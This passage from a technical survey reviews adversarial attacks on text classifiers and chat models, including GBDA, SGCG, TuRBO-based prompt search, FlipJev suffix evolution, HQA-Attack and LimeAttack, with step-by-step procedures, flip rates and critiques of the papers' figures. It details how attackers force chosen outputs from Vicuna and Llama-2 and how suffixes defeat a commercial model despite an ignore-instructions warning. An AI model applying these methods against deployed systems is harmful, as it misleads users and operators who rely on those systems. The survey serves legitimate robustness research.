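| Yelp (service reviews) | 97.3% → 4.4% (0.94) | 96.3% → 3.4% (0.93) | 97.8% → 2.9% (0.94) |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 93.0% → 1.8% (0.96) | 87.6% → 0.1% (0.97) | 93.8% → 7.6% (0.98) |
| MNLI, matched | 84.6% → 5.5/11.3% (0.82/0.86) | 76.9% → 5.4/13.1% (0.84/0.86) | 81.7% → 2.8/11.0% (0.82/0.88) |
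| MNLI, mismatched | 84.5% → 4.7/11.8% (0.80/0.87) | 76.3% → 4.1/10.6% (0.85/0.86) | 82.5% → 4.2/13.5% (0.85/0.88) |

These figures come from the published conference paper. An earlier preprint by Guo and colleagues reports a slightly stronger attack on BERT for AG News, which lowers accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% at a similarity of 0.82. For XLM on matched MNLI, it reports 1.3/8.4%, at similarities of only 0.74/0.80. The published attack thus kept the texts closer to the originals but fooled the model less often.

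Each MNLI example pairs a premise with a hypothesis that may or may not follow from it. In each pair of figures, the first is for attacks that change only the hypothesis and the second for attacks that change only the premise. The matched test set covers the same kinds of text as the training data, and the mismatched set covers other kinds. Premises were harder to attack, and every accuracy above 10% in the table comes from a premise attack. Premises are usually longer, so a few replacements change a smaller part of the text, which may also explain their higher similarity.

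The paper's examples raise doubts about how many of the entailment flips are valid. One hypothesis contradicts its premise because it includes the phrase "no assigned value". GBDA replaces "no" with "varying", which removes the contradiction, and the classifier's prediction changes to entailment. Another edit turns "isn't a fair representation" into a garbled phrase without the negation. In both cases, a reader might well conclude that the original label no longer applies, but Guo and colleagues present the examples as preserving most of the original meaning.

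The human study of GBDA tested how noticeable its changes were, not their validity. Crowd workers saw an unmodified Yelp review and an altered one, and had ten seconds to pick the altered one. Over more than 3,000 trials, they were right in 76.06% of cases for GBDA and 78.04% for BAE, compared with 50% for guessing. GBDA's changes are therefore about as noticeable as BAE's, but GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy on Yelp much further. GBDA has lower flip rates on news in later benchmarks. For example, Abad Rocamora and colleagues report 42% for BERT.

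### Transfer to other models

Once GBDA has optimised its matrix, the attacker can draw as many texts as needed and try them on a different model. The attacker needs only the victim's labels to know when to stop, whereas BERT-Attack and BAE need its scores. Guo and colleagues optimised the matrix on GPT-2 and sent up to 1,000 draws per text to BERT. The table shows BERT's accuracy after the attack, the number of queries and the similarity.

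| Task | GBDA from GPT-2 | BERT-Attack | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 8.8% (107 queries, 0.69) | 10.6% (213, 0.63) | 13.0% (419, 0.75) |
| Yelp | 2.6% (43, 0.83) | 5.1% (273, 0.77) | 12.0% (434, 0.90) |
| IMDB | 8.5% (116, 0.92) | 11.4% (454, 0.86) | 24.0% (592, 0.95) |
| MNLI matched, hypothesis | 2.3% (37, 0.75) | 7.9% (19, 0.55) | 25.4% (68, 0.88) |
| MNLI matched, premise | 10.8% (133, 0.79) | 11.9% (44, 0.68) | 36.2% (120, 0.88) |

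Accuracy after the attack was lowest with GBDA on every task. Its texts were closer to the originals than BERT-Attack's, though not as close as BAE's. It used fewer queries than BERT-Attack on reviews and news but more on entailment. The query counts leave out the work on GPT-2, which the attacker first had to train on the same task.

The comparison with BERT-Attack may not be exact. The BERT-Attack figures are identical to those in *BERT-ATTACK* (2020), where the victim model's original accuracy on AG News was 94.2%, not 95.1%. The two attacks were therefore probably tested on slightly different classifiers.

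The same GPT-2 matrices also worked against three other models. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 13.1% for ALBERT, from 95.2% to 17.4% for RoBERTa and from 93.8% to 12.1% for XLNet. These attacks took 149 to 205 queries per text.

Texts that transfer to another model are somewhat less similar to the originals. On AG News, texts that fooled BERT had an average similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.90 for texts that fooled GPT-2 itself. Guo and colleagues tried λ_sim values of 10, 20 and 50 and found that lower values led to larger changes, which transferred better. With higher values, the attacker needed more queries to reduce the victim's accuracy to the same level.

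The attacker does not need the victim's training data either, although a mismatch can weaken the attack. With GPT-2 trained on Yelp reviews, the attack cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 93.0% to 11.1%, almost as low as the 8.5% with matching data. When GPT-2 was trained on IMDB instead, the attack cut BERT's accuracy on Yelp only to 26.1%, compared with 2.6% with matching data. Film reviews may contain too little of the vocabulary of restaurants and services to train the surrogate well for Yelp.

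### SGCG and greedy acceptance

GBDA minimises the average loss over all the texts it might draw, even though an attacker needs only one good text. It also accepts every update, including those that make the loss much worse. GCG tests real prompts and keeps the best of each batch, but it stores only the current tokens, so it loses information from earlier gradients. Soft Greedy Coordinate Gradient (SGCG), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the two approaches.

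SGCG keeps both the scores and one particular draw of noise. Together they determine a single prompt, because the token with the highest total wins at each position. Each step works as follows:

1. Pick a random position in the prompt.
2. Move that position's scores a small step in the direction that should lower the loss.
3. Draw new noise for the position and find the token with the highest total.
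4. Compute the true loss of the prompt with this token.
5. If the loss is the lowest among the last k candidates, keep the new scores, noise and token. Otherwise, discard all three.

The number k is set to the length of the prompt. Accepted steps accumulate in the scores and make some tokens more likely to be drawn later. Rejected steps don't change the scores, unlike in PEZ, where every update moves the continuous copy. After k failed candidates, the loss of the current prompt is no longer part of the comparison, so SGCG can accept a slightly worse prompt and perhaps escape a dead end.

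SGCG gives the victim real tokens at every step, so it avoids GBDA's mismatch between averaged vectors and final text. Its gradient is still approximate because it uses a straight-through estimator, which selects a real token in the forward pass but substitutes a smooth function for that selection in the backward pass. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the usual version, in which the substitute is the softmax of the noisy scores. Wang and colleagues got better results by treating the selection as if it passed the noisy scores on unchanged. They also found that a straight-through estimator considerably improved GBDA.

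### SGCG on classification

Wang and colleagues searched for classification prompts using few training examples, and compared SGCG with GCG, the Gumbel-softmax method from GBDA, and FluentPrompt without its fluency term. The table shows average accuracy over five runs, first for GPT-2 Large and then for the smaller OPT-350M.

| Task | FluentPrompt, no fluency term | Gumbel-softmax | GCG | SGCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
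| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 84.98 / 80.09% | 83.92 / 78.00% | 87.59 / 87.02% | 87.39 / 88.00% |
| IMDB | 79.93 / 74.75% | 77.67 / 75.30% | 81.57 / 73.03% | 81.85 / 71.85% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 83.30 / 72.20% | 79.39 / 76.65% | 84.31 / 84.62% | 86.12 / 83.99% |
| Yelp | 87.08 / 83.35% | 85.02 / 82.76% | 87.88 / 82.97% | 88.29 / 84.68% |
| DBPedia | 46.93 / 53.35% | 50.11 / 76.80% | 66.99 / 70.69% | 70.79 / 69.30% |
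| AG News | 54.34 / 73.10% | 56.21 / 75.21% | 75.87 / 78.38% | 76.39 / 78.48% |

SGCG leads GCG by an average of only 1.1 points on GPT-2 Large, mostly because of DBPedia and Amazon, and the two methods are nearly level on OPT-350M. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little without a measure of the spread between runs. Both methods are far ahead of the other two on topics with GPT-2 Large.

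The surprisingly high score of 76.80% for Gumbel-softmax on DBPedia with OPT-350M may be a mistake. In a second comparison, of prompts with 5, 10 and 20 tokens, the 20-token results for GCG and SGCG are identical to those in the table, but the Gumbel-softmax result is 54.58%.

Longer prompts generally improved accuracy. SGCG's accuracy on DBPedia rose from 50.69% with five tokens to 69.23% with ten, then barely changed with 20. But on IMDB, it fell from 73.70% with five tokens to 71.85% with 20. Wang and colleagues suspect that longer prompts fit the few training reviews too closely.

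They also ran SGCG on OPT-350M without the rule for rejecting candidates.

| Task | Without greedy acceptance | With |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 75.29% | 88.00% |
| IMDB | 74.39% | 71.85% |
| Amazon | 68.06% | 83.99% |
| Yelp | 81.72% | 84.68% |

Without the rule, accuracy fell by 3 to 16 points on three of the four tasks. On these tasks, checking the true loss before accepting a change matters more than the choice between SGCG and GCG. IMDB is again the exception, which fits the explanation that a search can overfit a small training set.

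### SGCG on forced outputs

In a second set of experiments, the prompt had to make a chat model produce a chosen output after a film-review sentence. Wang and colleagues tested Vicuna and Llama-2 with three kinds of target: one random token ("Single"), three random tokens ("Multiple") and a grammatical sentence unrelated to the input ("Fluent"). The prompts, including those for "Fluent" targets, are strings of unrelated words, word fragments and symbols.

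The table shows the loss, with accuracy in brackets. Accuracy here appears to be the share of target tokens that the model predicted correctly.

| Model and target | FluentPrompt, no fluency term | GCG | SGCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, Single | 0.99 (80%) | 0.31 (100%) | 0.02 (100%) |
| Vicuna, Multiple | 6.82 (15.28%) | 3.11 (45.83%) | 2.66 (52.22%) |
| Vicuna, Fluent | 1.91 (63.07%) | 0.90 (76.92%) | 0.72 (80.77%) |
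| Llama-2, Single | 4.08 (0%) | 0.04 (100%) | 0.04 (100%) |
| Llama-2, Multiple | 6.34 (19.44%) | 3.33 (45.83%) | 2.86 (47.22%) |
| Llama-2, Fluent | 2.16 (50.77%) | 1.13 (72.31%) | 0.75 (80.77%) |

SGCG had a lower loss than GCG in five of the six cases and a very slightly higher loss in the sixth. Its advantage was more consistent than on classification, but the gain in accuracy was still modest. A fluent sentence was easier to force than three random tokens, probably because each word of a sentence makes the next one more predictable. FluentPrompt, which never checks whether a new token lowers the loss, did much worse on every target.

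## Black-box search with scores or outputs

An attacker who cannot compute gradients can still send texts to the victim model and compare the results. If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can compute the loss from them. If it returns generated text, the attacker must score that text with a separate program, such as a sentiment classifier. Each query gives the loss of only one text, whereas a single backward pass estimates the loss for every possible token at every position. Black-box methods therefore depend heavily on how they use past results to choose the next text.

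### Token Space Projection

Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, search in embedding space, as PEZ does, but without gradients. Each round has four steps:

1. Propose candidates, each consisting of one vector for every token of the prompt.
2. Project every vector to the nearest token on a list of allowed tokens.
3. Send the resulting prompts to the victim and compute the loss from its answers.
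4. Use the losses to choose the next candidates.

They call the second step Token Space Projection. A generative model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the search minimises the average loss over n answers:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(Rᵢ)

Here R₁ to Rₙ are the victim's answers to the projected prompt, and n is 5. The attacker chooses ℓ to suit the goal. For example, an attacker who wants the victim to write negative text can set ℓ to the negative logarithm of the probability that a sentiment classifier gives to "negative". The list of allowed tokens rules out trivial solutions. If the goal is to make an image generator draw dogs, the list leaves out "puppy" and "labrador".

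The victim receives only text, so the vectors can come from any model's embedding table. For their text experiments, Maus and colleagues use a small BERT model with 128 numbers per token, which makes a six-token prompt a point in 768 dimensions. The loss always comes from real tokens, so prompt waywardness cannot mislead the search. Projection can still waste queries, because many different vectors give the same prompt. *GRAPE* (2026) describes a related "quantization effect" in a test that limits the search to 5,014 existing prompts. Even if the optimiser finds a promising direction, it must use the nearest available prompt, which may limit its progress.

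### Square Attack and TuRBO

Maus and colleagues try two ways of choosing the next vectors. The simpler one, Square Attack, is a random search. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it for images, where it changes square patches at random positions. The version for prompts has no squares:

1. Choose a random tenth of the coordinates, about 77 of the 768.
2. Make several copies of the current vectors, and in each copy draw new random values for these coordinates, close to the old ones.
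3. Project each copy to a prompt and measure its loss.
4. Continue with the best copy, unless the current vectors have a lower loss.

On average, this changes about 13 of the 128 numbers for each token, so many tokens may stay the same in a given round. But the search keeps the changed vectors, so small changes can add up until a token switches.

The step size depends on how much the losses varied in the previous round. Maus and colleagues want to avoid large steps near the end of the search, but their published formula divides by the standard deviation of the losses. That would make the steps larger when the losses are similar, so the formula may contain an error.

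The second optimiser, TuRBO, uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the points tested so far. For any untested point, the model gives a predicted loss and an uncertainty. Suppose the lowest loss so far is 1.9, and the model predicts 2.0 ± 0.1 for one point and 2.3 ± 0.8 for another. The second point may be the better one to test despite its higher predicted loss, because its actual loss could plausibly be as low as 1.5.

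In hundreds of dimensions, almost every point is far from all the tested ones, so the model's predictions are uncertain nearly everywhere and the search explores too much. *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (2019) introduced TuRBO, which addresses this by limiting each search to a trust region, a box centred on the best point found so far. The box doubles in width after several improvements in a row and halves after several failures in a row.

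Maus and colleagues keep TuRBO's default settings. *Comparison of High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization Algorithms on BBOB* (2023) lists these as a starting width of 0.8, a maximum of 1.6 and a doubling after three successes. If the width falls below 0.5⁷ (about 0.008), which takes seven halvings from 0.8, the search restarts with a new box. According to *Large-Scale Bayesian Optimisation Using Uncertainty-Calibrated Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Trust Regions* (2026), TuRBO then also discards the old box's statistical model, so the new search cannot build on it.

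TuRBO did much better than Square Attack in experiments with an image generator. With no restriction on tokens, it found prompts that mostly produced the intended kind of object for 18.5% of 400 kinds, compared with 1.5% for Square Attack.

### Results on generated text

For text, Maus and colleagues attacked Vicuna 13B, an open chat model. They tried to make its answers have high perplexity under GPT-2, as nonsense would. The search added six tokens before an ordinary request, such as explaining a Python feature or correcting a sentence's grammar. They ran 20 searches per request, each with up to 5,000 prompts, and stopped a search early after 2,000 prompts without progress. Vicuna answered each prompt five times, so a full search generated 25,000 answers. Each prompt's score was the average perplexity of the middle three answers, which limited the effect of outliers.

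The searches often raised perplexity about tenfold, but the answers were not always nonsensical. One prompt made Vicuna respond to the grammar request with a sensible German version of the sentence. GPT-2 was trained mostly on English text, so it tends to assign low probability even to fluent German. The prompt was also fragile, and without its apostrophe Vicuna no longer answered consistently in German.

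Other answers were clearer failures. When asked to explain the Python feature, Vicuna produced German greetings for a video channel. It also linked a mathematics problem to theorems that do not exist, and in another example it repeated a single word over and over. A language model soon starts to predict such repetition, so this last answer may not have had a high perplexity. Maus and colleagues do not report how many answers failed to do what the user had asked.

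They also acknowledge that the search needs a loss that changes gradually, not just a record of success or failure. They tested only open models because the many queries needed would have been too expensive on a commercial service such as ChatGPT.

### When there is no original text

Maus and colleagues also search for standalone prompts, with no user request after them, but only for images. Similarity to an input doesn't apply to these free prompts because they don't modify an existing text. Flip rate doesn't apply either, because there is no initially correct answer to change. As with universal triggers, the only remaining constraints are on length and vocabulary.

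In the text experiments, the request stays in the input word for word, so the relevant test is whether the added words change its meaning. A similarity score does not measure this well. Fluency could still be measured in both settings, but the perplexities in these experiments are for the answers, not the prompts, which are mostly strings of unrelated words.

Bayesian optimisation can also start from an existing text. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2022) uses it to choose edits directly, without embeddings to project. The statistical model updates its estimate of which positions matter most during the search, whereas most earlier black-box attacks fix that estimate in advance. Once the attack succeeds, a further step looks for a version with fewer changes. Lee and colleagues report higher flip rates than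 earlier attacks, with fewer queries and fewer changed words. Similarity is meaningful again because every candidate is an edited version of a known text.

### Evolving a suffix word by word

In *FlipJev*, Liu and colleagues attack Jev, a commercial model that answers in about 0.3 seconds and costs around $0.10 for 2,000 queries on an email. A slow method of generating candidates would waste this speed, so they use simple word edits instead of a language model.

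Their method is an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidates, makes random changes to the best ones and selects the best of the results. To change a correct "yes" to "no" on one document, it works as follows:

1. Start with a short handwritten suffix.
2. Make 64 new suffixes from the best ones so far, with one to three random edits each. An edit may replace, insert, delete, move or copy words, or combine parts of two suffixes.
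3. Add each new suffix to the document and query Jev.
4. Rank the old and new suffixes together and keep the best 16.
5. Repeat from step 2. After every ten rounds without progress, allow one more edit per suffix.

New words come from a list of about 110 entries, which includes punctuation and general words such as "topic" and "therefore". Some edits also insert random characters.

The ranking puts suffixes that flip the answer first. Within each group, it orders them by:

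P(no) − 0.0025 · (number of tokens)

For example, an 8-token suffix that gives "no" a probability of 0.45 scores 0.43. A 24-token suffix that reaches 0.48 scores 0.42, so the shorter suffix ranks higher. Each request also includes three other versions of the question for Jev, and the answers break ties.

Jev's probabilities vary slightly when the same request is repeated, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04 on attacked emails. A search that tries thousands of suffixes will therefore find some that cross 50% only by luck. The method queries each apparent success three more times and accepts it if at least two of these queries flip the answer. Suppose a suffix's probability of "no" averages 0.46 and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.035. A single query then crosses 50% about 13% of the time, but at least two out of three do so only about 4% of the time.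 After confirming a flip, the search deletes any words that aren't needed for it and tests the shortened suffix again.

The search is limited to 2,000 queries per document, enough for about 31 rounds. To find a universal suffix, it instead averages P(no) over ten training documents and tries up to 5,000 suffixes. Each suffix takes ten queries, so a full universal search takes about 50,000.

### FlipJev's flip rates

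Liu and colleagues tested 12 datasets, including emails, news, patents, court decisions and scientific papers. They attacked only documents that Jev had judged correctly and confidently. On most datasets, this meant a "yes" with a probability of at least 80%. The results therefore don't cover errors in the other direction, from "no" to "yes".

Searches on single documents flipped between 5% and 65% of the targets, depending on the dataset. Universal suffixes flipped between 3% and 67% of documents not used in the search. Across nine public datasets combined, the rates were 32% for single documents and 43% for universal suffixes. Unmodified documents and documents with a neutral note never flipped. Simple instructions to give the wrong answer also failed in all 10,240 tests on emails.

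A suffix made for other documents can beat one made for the document itself. On encyclopedia entries, the success rates were 63% and 5%, respectively. Part of the reason is that the universal search can use about 25 times as many queries. Most of the successful searches on single documents needed more than 1,000 of their 2,000 queries, and the number of flips was still rising when the budget ran out, so the low single-document rates partly reflect unfinished searches.

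The search needed feedback from the probabilities. In a comparison on three emails, random edits without feedback never raised the probability of "no" above 7%. The evolutionary search and a simpler method that keeps only one candidate both flipped the same email within 1,500 queries. On the other two, the evolutionary search raised the probability of "no" to 48% and the simpler method to about 25%. This suggests that keeping a population helps, but three emails are too few to be sure.

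A universal suffix can also work on a different question. Across 72 combinations of a suffix and a new dataset, the average flip rate was 18%. One suffix, found on scientific papers, flipped 90% to 100% of documents in five other datasets without further queries.

The successful suffixes depend mostly on their exact wording, and shuffling the words removed every flip. A warning in the question to ignore instructions in the document did not help overall, and flips rose from 46% to 59% in a repeat test. But the suffixes from five datasets never flipped the answer when Jev had to choose between named options instead of judging whether a statement was true.

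Most of these flips are probably valid because the suffixes cannot contain words about the subject, although Liu and colleagues did not ask readers to check. They exclude film reviews, where the search flipped 13 of 20, from their totals because a suffix can add an opinion to a review. The suffixes are short but far from fluent, and some contain stray symbols or invisible characters. A suffix makes up about 0.5% of a full scientific paper, but the universal suffix adds 12 tokens to questions that average 15 tokens in the shortest dataset.

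### Replacing words under a similarity check

With question-answering models, an attacker often sees only the answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking*, present an attack for this setting called Adaptive Greedy Local Search. It rewrites the question from left to right:

1. Split the question into clauses and mark the end of each one as a checkpoint.
2. Mask the verbs and plural nouns.
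3. For each gap, ask BERT for possible words and rank them by probability.
4. Fill the gap with the word at the current rank.
5. At each checkpoint, compare the new text so far with the original. If the similarity is too low, move up the ranking to more probable words. If it is high, move down to less probable ones.
6. Send the finished question to the victim.

Zhang and colleagues describe the similarity threshold as dynamic, but their experiments fix it at 0.80. The search instead varies the rank of the replacement word. It chooses replacements by similarity alone and uses the victim model's answer only to check whether the attack has worked. The method therefore moves away from the original text with no information about which changes are likely to cause an error.

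In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the question is how much bubble bath a hotel worker needs for 13 double and 14 single rooms. The attack replaces "works" with "is employed" and "runs" with "prepares" but leaves the numbers alone, so the correct answer stays the same. But BERT's suggestions can reverse the meaning, as with BAE, and they did not test validity with human readers.

They attacked nine models, including GPT-4 and versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The table shows the range of flip rates across these models.

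| Dataset | Type of question | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 40–91% |
| MathQA | Mathematics | 17–81% |
| SQuAD | Answers found in a passage | 1–43% |
| StrategyQA | Several steps of reasoning | 2–34% |

The high flip rates on mathematics come partly from a low starting accuracy. The models had to answer without showing any steps, and GPT-4 solved only 27.5% of the original GSM8K questions. The attack reduced this to 2.5%, a flip rate of 91%. An answer near the limit of a model's ability may change after almost any rewording. The scoring also counted a correct number as wrong if it was in a different format.

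The samples may have been much smaller than the 1,000 questions per dataset that Zhang and colleagues report. Every accuracy in their main GSM8K results is a multiple of 2.5 percentage points, as it would be with 40 questions. In another experiment, one Llama model's accuracy on unaltered GSM8K questions varied between 25% and 55%, which would be very unlikely with samples of 1,000. If there were 40 questions, GPT-4's flip rate of 91% would mean that its correct answers fell from 11 to one.

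Adjusting the rank seems to help. On GSM8K, it gave flip rates of 50% to 91% on four models, compared with 14% to 42% when the attack always took the word in the middle of the ranking. But lowering the similarity threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 reduced the flip rate on all four models tested. The lower threshold allows every text that the higher one does, so an effective search should do at least as well. The drop could come from small samples, or from a search that ignores the victim model's answers.

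Zhang and colleagues also compared their attack with nine others on GPT-3.5-turbo, and it had the highest flip rate on all three datasets. On SQuAD 2.0, they report a flip rate of 83.09%, against 83.02% for the next best attack, but their accuracy figures imply rates of about 82.5% and 79.0%. The lead was clearer on the two mathematics datasets, at 7 and 12 percentage points.

### Searching for whole sentences

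Replacing single words leaves the structure of a sentence mostly unchanged. *SPARTA* can change the whole sentence at once, because it searches the latent space of a text autoencoder. The encoder turns a sentence into one vector, and the decoder turns the vector back into a sentence. Nearby vectors tend to decode to sentences with similar meanings.

The attack targets models that take an image and a text query, such as a question about what a girl might use to eat her dessert, and mark the matching part of the image. It succeeds if the marked area fits the correct one less well, rather than if a label changes. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover. If they cover 120 pixels in total and overlap in 60, the score is 0.5.

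The attack on one query works as follows:

1. Encode the query as a vector z₀ of 768 numbers.
2. Draw 32 vectors from a normal distribution centred on z₀.
3. Decode each vector into a sentence and send it to the victim with the image.
4. Give each vector a reward, which is higher when the overlap is lower.
5. Shift the distribution towards the vectors with better rewards than expected.
6. Repeat from step 2 with the new distribution, for 100 rounds.

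The fifth step uses proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method that limits how far each update can move the distribution. A penalty of λ · |μ − z₀|², where μ is the centre of the distribution, keeps the search near the original query.

The evaluation counts an attack as successful only if the overlap score falls by at least 10% of its original value and a language model gives the sentence full marks as a paraphrase. Automatic filters also reject sentences with low similarity, changed capitalisation or changed final punctuation. The table shows the range of success rates across six versions of the victim models.

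| Attack | LLMSeg-40k | ReasonSeg |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 1.7–8.4% | 4.9–14.4% |
| One paraphrase by Qwen3-32B | 18.5–25.1% | 16.6–24.9% |
| PAIR (ten rewrites with feedback) | 14.0–29.5% | 19.9–31.8% |
| SPARTA | 23.9–44.5% | 23.1–40.8% |

SPARTA did best on every model except one on ReasonSeg, where PAIR was ahead. But a single paraphrase written without any search succeeded about a fifth of the time, so many of these failures don't require an adversary. SPARTA also used far more queries. Its listed settings amount to 3,200 per text, while PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the text, had ten attempts.

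Some of the successful sentences are probably not valid paraphrases. According to human labels on 310 sentence pairs, only 67% of the pairs that the automatic evaluation accepted were valid. If the same rate holds for SPARTA's sentences, a 42% success rate would fall to about 28%.

The autoencoder is another source of error. Even when the vector is unchanged, the decoder does not always reproduce the original query, and its average BLEU score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the 768 coordinates mainly encodes sentence length, with a correlation of −0.96, so a step in that direction may only change the query's length. *SPARTA* also notes that some of its paraphrases are grammatical but sound unnatural.

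GBDA needed extensive tuning before it could serve as a baseline. The researchers replaced its margin loss with one for marked areas and tested all 36 combinations of three fluency weights, four similarity weights and three learning rates on 200 queries with one victim model. This took about 31 hours on 24 A100 graphics processors, or about six processor-minutes per attack, compared with the 20 seconds Guo and colleagues reported for text classifiers. The best setting had a fluency weight of 1 and a similarity weight of 150, both within the range Guo and colleagues had used. Even after this tuning and with full access to gradients, GBDA had the lowest success rates.

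## Black-box search with labels only

An attacker who sees only labels learns little from most single edits, because they don't change the label. Labels are more informative near the decision boundary, the border between texts that the victim labels differently.

*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* writes the problem as:

maximise Sim(x, x′) + δ(x′)

Here Sim is the similarity between the original text x and the new text x′, and δ is 0 if the label has changed and −∞ if it has not. All texts that keep the correct label therefore have the same value, so the search cannot tell which of them are closer to flipping it. Texts that flip the label can be ranked by similarity, which the attacker can compute without a query. The usual attack therefore makes a large change that flips the label, then moves the text back towards the original while keeping the label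 flipped.

### Flipping the label first, then restoring words

The attack replaces randomly chosen words with random synonyms and queries the victim model after each replacement. The original version stops when the label flips or it has replaced 30% of the words. The synonyms are the 50 nearest words in counter-fitted embeddings, restricted to the same part of speech.

Suppose four replacements turn the earlier 14-word film review into "The film starts sluggishly, but the acting is terrific and the finale shifted me", and the classifier labels it "negative". The attacker then tries to restore the original words, beginning with the one that would raise similarity most. The table follows the procedure in *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which ranks the words again after each successful restoration.

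| Query | Word put back | Label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | moved | positive | "shifted" stays |
| 2 | slowly | negative | "slowly" returns |
| 3 | moved | positive | "shifted" stays |
| 4 | superb | positive | "terrific" stays |
| 5 | ending | negative | "ending" returns |
| 6 | moved | positive | "shifted" stays |
| 7 | superb | positive | "terrific" stays |

Only two replacements remain, and both are necessary for the flip. The attacker now looks for better synonyms. If "touched" also keeps the label at "negative", the review becomes "The film starts slowly, but the acting is terrific and the ending touched me." A reader would still call this positive, so the flip is valid.

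Labels are informative when the text lies close to the decision boundary. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses this to estimate which words matter, by substituting words in a text that already fools the victim model and recording whether the label changes.

The original method refines the text with a genetic algorithm, which needs many queries to maintain a population of candidates. *TextHoaxer* uses fewer queries by refining a single candidate.

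### HQA-Attack

HQA-Attack also works on one text at a time:

1. Replace words with random synonyms until the label flips.
2. Put back the original word that raises similarity most without undoing the flip. Repeat until no word can go back.
3. Choose an order for the remaining replacements at random, favouring those closest in meaning to the original word.
4. For each one, test five random synonyms on the victim. Keep the one that gives the highest similarity while the flip holds.
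5. Draw five synonyms of that word and use their similarity scores to estimate a direction in embedding space that should raise similarity further.
6. Among the original word's synonyms that keep the flip, choose the one that lies most nearly in this direction.
7. Start again from the original text and insert the chosen words one by one until the label flips. Then return to step 2.

The direction in step 5 is a weighted sum:

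u = Σ αⱼ · (vⱼ − v)

Here v is the embedding of the word from step 4 and vⱼ is the embedding of its j-th synonym. The weight αⱼ is the change in similarity from substituting that synonym, divided by the sum of the absolute changes for all the synonyms. Suppose the current similarity is 0.80 and there are two synonyms, which would change it to 0.86 and 0.78. The changes are +0.06 and −0.02, so the weights are 0.75 and −0.25, and the search moves towards the first synonym and away from the second. This resembles a gradient step, but it aims to raise the similarity score and uses the victim only to rule out words that undo the flip.

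Restoring words can be expensive. With n replaced words, step 2 takes up to n(n + 1)/2 queries, or 820 for 40 words.

Liu and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers with a budget of 1,000 queries per text. All the attacks they compared use the same random start, which determines how many labels flip, so the attacks differ only in text quality.

| Task | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Similarity | TextHoaxer's similarity |
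|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film-review sentences) | 1.0% | 11.1% | 74.2% | 67.3% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.1% | 3.6% | 89.2% | 84.7% |
| Yelp (service reviews) | 0.6% | 6.8% | 81.9% | 73.8% |
| AG News (news topics) | 2.8% | 11.0% | 73.8% | 63.2% |
| Yahoo (question topics) | 0.8% | 5.6% | 76.4% | 70.2% |
| SNLI (entailment) | 1.3% | 16.0% | 54.2% | 38.7% |
| MNLI, matched | 2.9% | 12.1% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
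| MNLI, mismatched | 1.7% | 11.5% | 65.4% | 54.4% |

These accuracies imply a flip rate above 95% for any classifier that was at least 60% accurate before the attack. HQA-Attack had the highest similarity on every task, though entailment texts still ended up far from the originals.

Restoring words matters most in long texts. Against a simpler classifier on IMDB, the random start changed 31% of the words and had 35% similarity to the original, while the finished texts had 3.3% of their words changed and 93.1% similarity. Without the restoring step, similarity reached only 72.9%. When the attack restored words but then chose synonyms at random, similarity still reached 92.2%.

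The attack also worked on two commercial services, Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, with 350 queries per text. On 100 film-review sentences of at least 20 words, similarity was 82% and perplexity 244 on Google Cloud, compared with 83% and 255 on Alibaba Cloud. TextHoaxer's perplexities were only slightly higher, at 253 and 261 respectively.

In one news story about Turkey's bid to join the European Union, the attack replaced "European" with "euro" and "enlargement" with "growth", which changed BERT's classification from world news to business. GBDA made a very similar edit to a story on the same subject.

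### LimeAttack

A random start can move a text so far from the original that the attacker runs out of queries before it reads well again. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LimeAttack*, start from the original instead and first estimate which words matter. The method borrows from LIME, a technique for explaining a model's predictions:

1. Make as many copies of the text as it has words, and mask random words in each copy.
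2. Query the victim for the label of each copy.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the label from which words are present. A word's coefficient is its estimated importance.
4. Take the words in order of importance and try up to 50 synonyms for each.
5. Keep about ten of the resulting texts and continue from them with the next word, until the label flips.

Masking several words at once makes the label more likely to change. If it never changes, the linear model has nothing to learn from. Long texts are also a problem, because a Yelp review of average length (133 words) would use up a budget of 100 queries before the attack tried any synonyms.

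Step 5 is a beam search, but without scores there is no way to rank texts by how close they are to flipping. Keeping the most similar texts would favour those that have changed little, so LimeAttack keeps a third from the most similar, a third from the least similar and a third at random. With BERT and a budget of 1,000 queries, this mixture flipped 39.3% of film-review sentences, compared with 35.8% when keeping only the most similar texts and 31.5% when keeping only the least similar. When the attack took the words in random order, it flipped 30.1%.

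The main experiments allowed 100 queries and counted an attack as successful only if it changed less than 10% of the words. The table shows results on BERT. The last column gives the highest flip rate among the four other label-only attacks.

| Task | Flip rate | Words changed | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 29.2% | 5.9% | 27.0% |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 27.8% | 5.7% | 26.1% |
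| AG News | 14.6% | 2.9% | 13.7% |
| Yahoo | 37.4% | 3.8% | 36.3% |
| SNLI | 29.1% | 8.4% | 28.3% |
| MNLI, matched | 49.7% | 7.7% | 49.1% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 56.3% | 7.6% | 56.0% |

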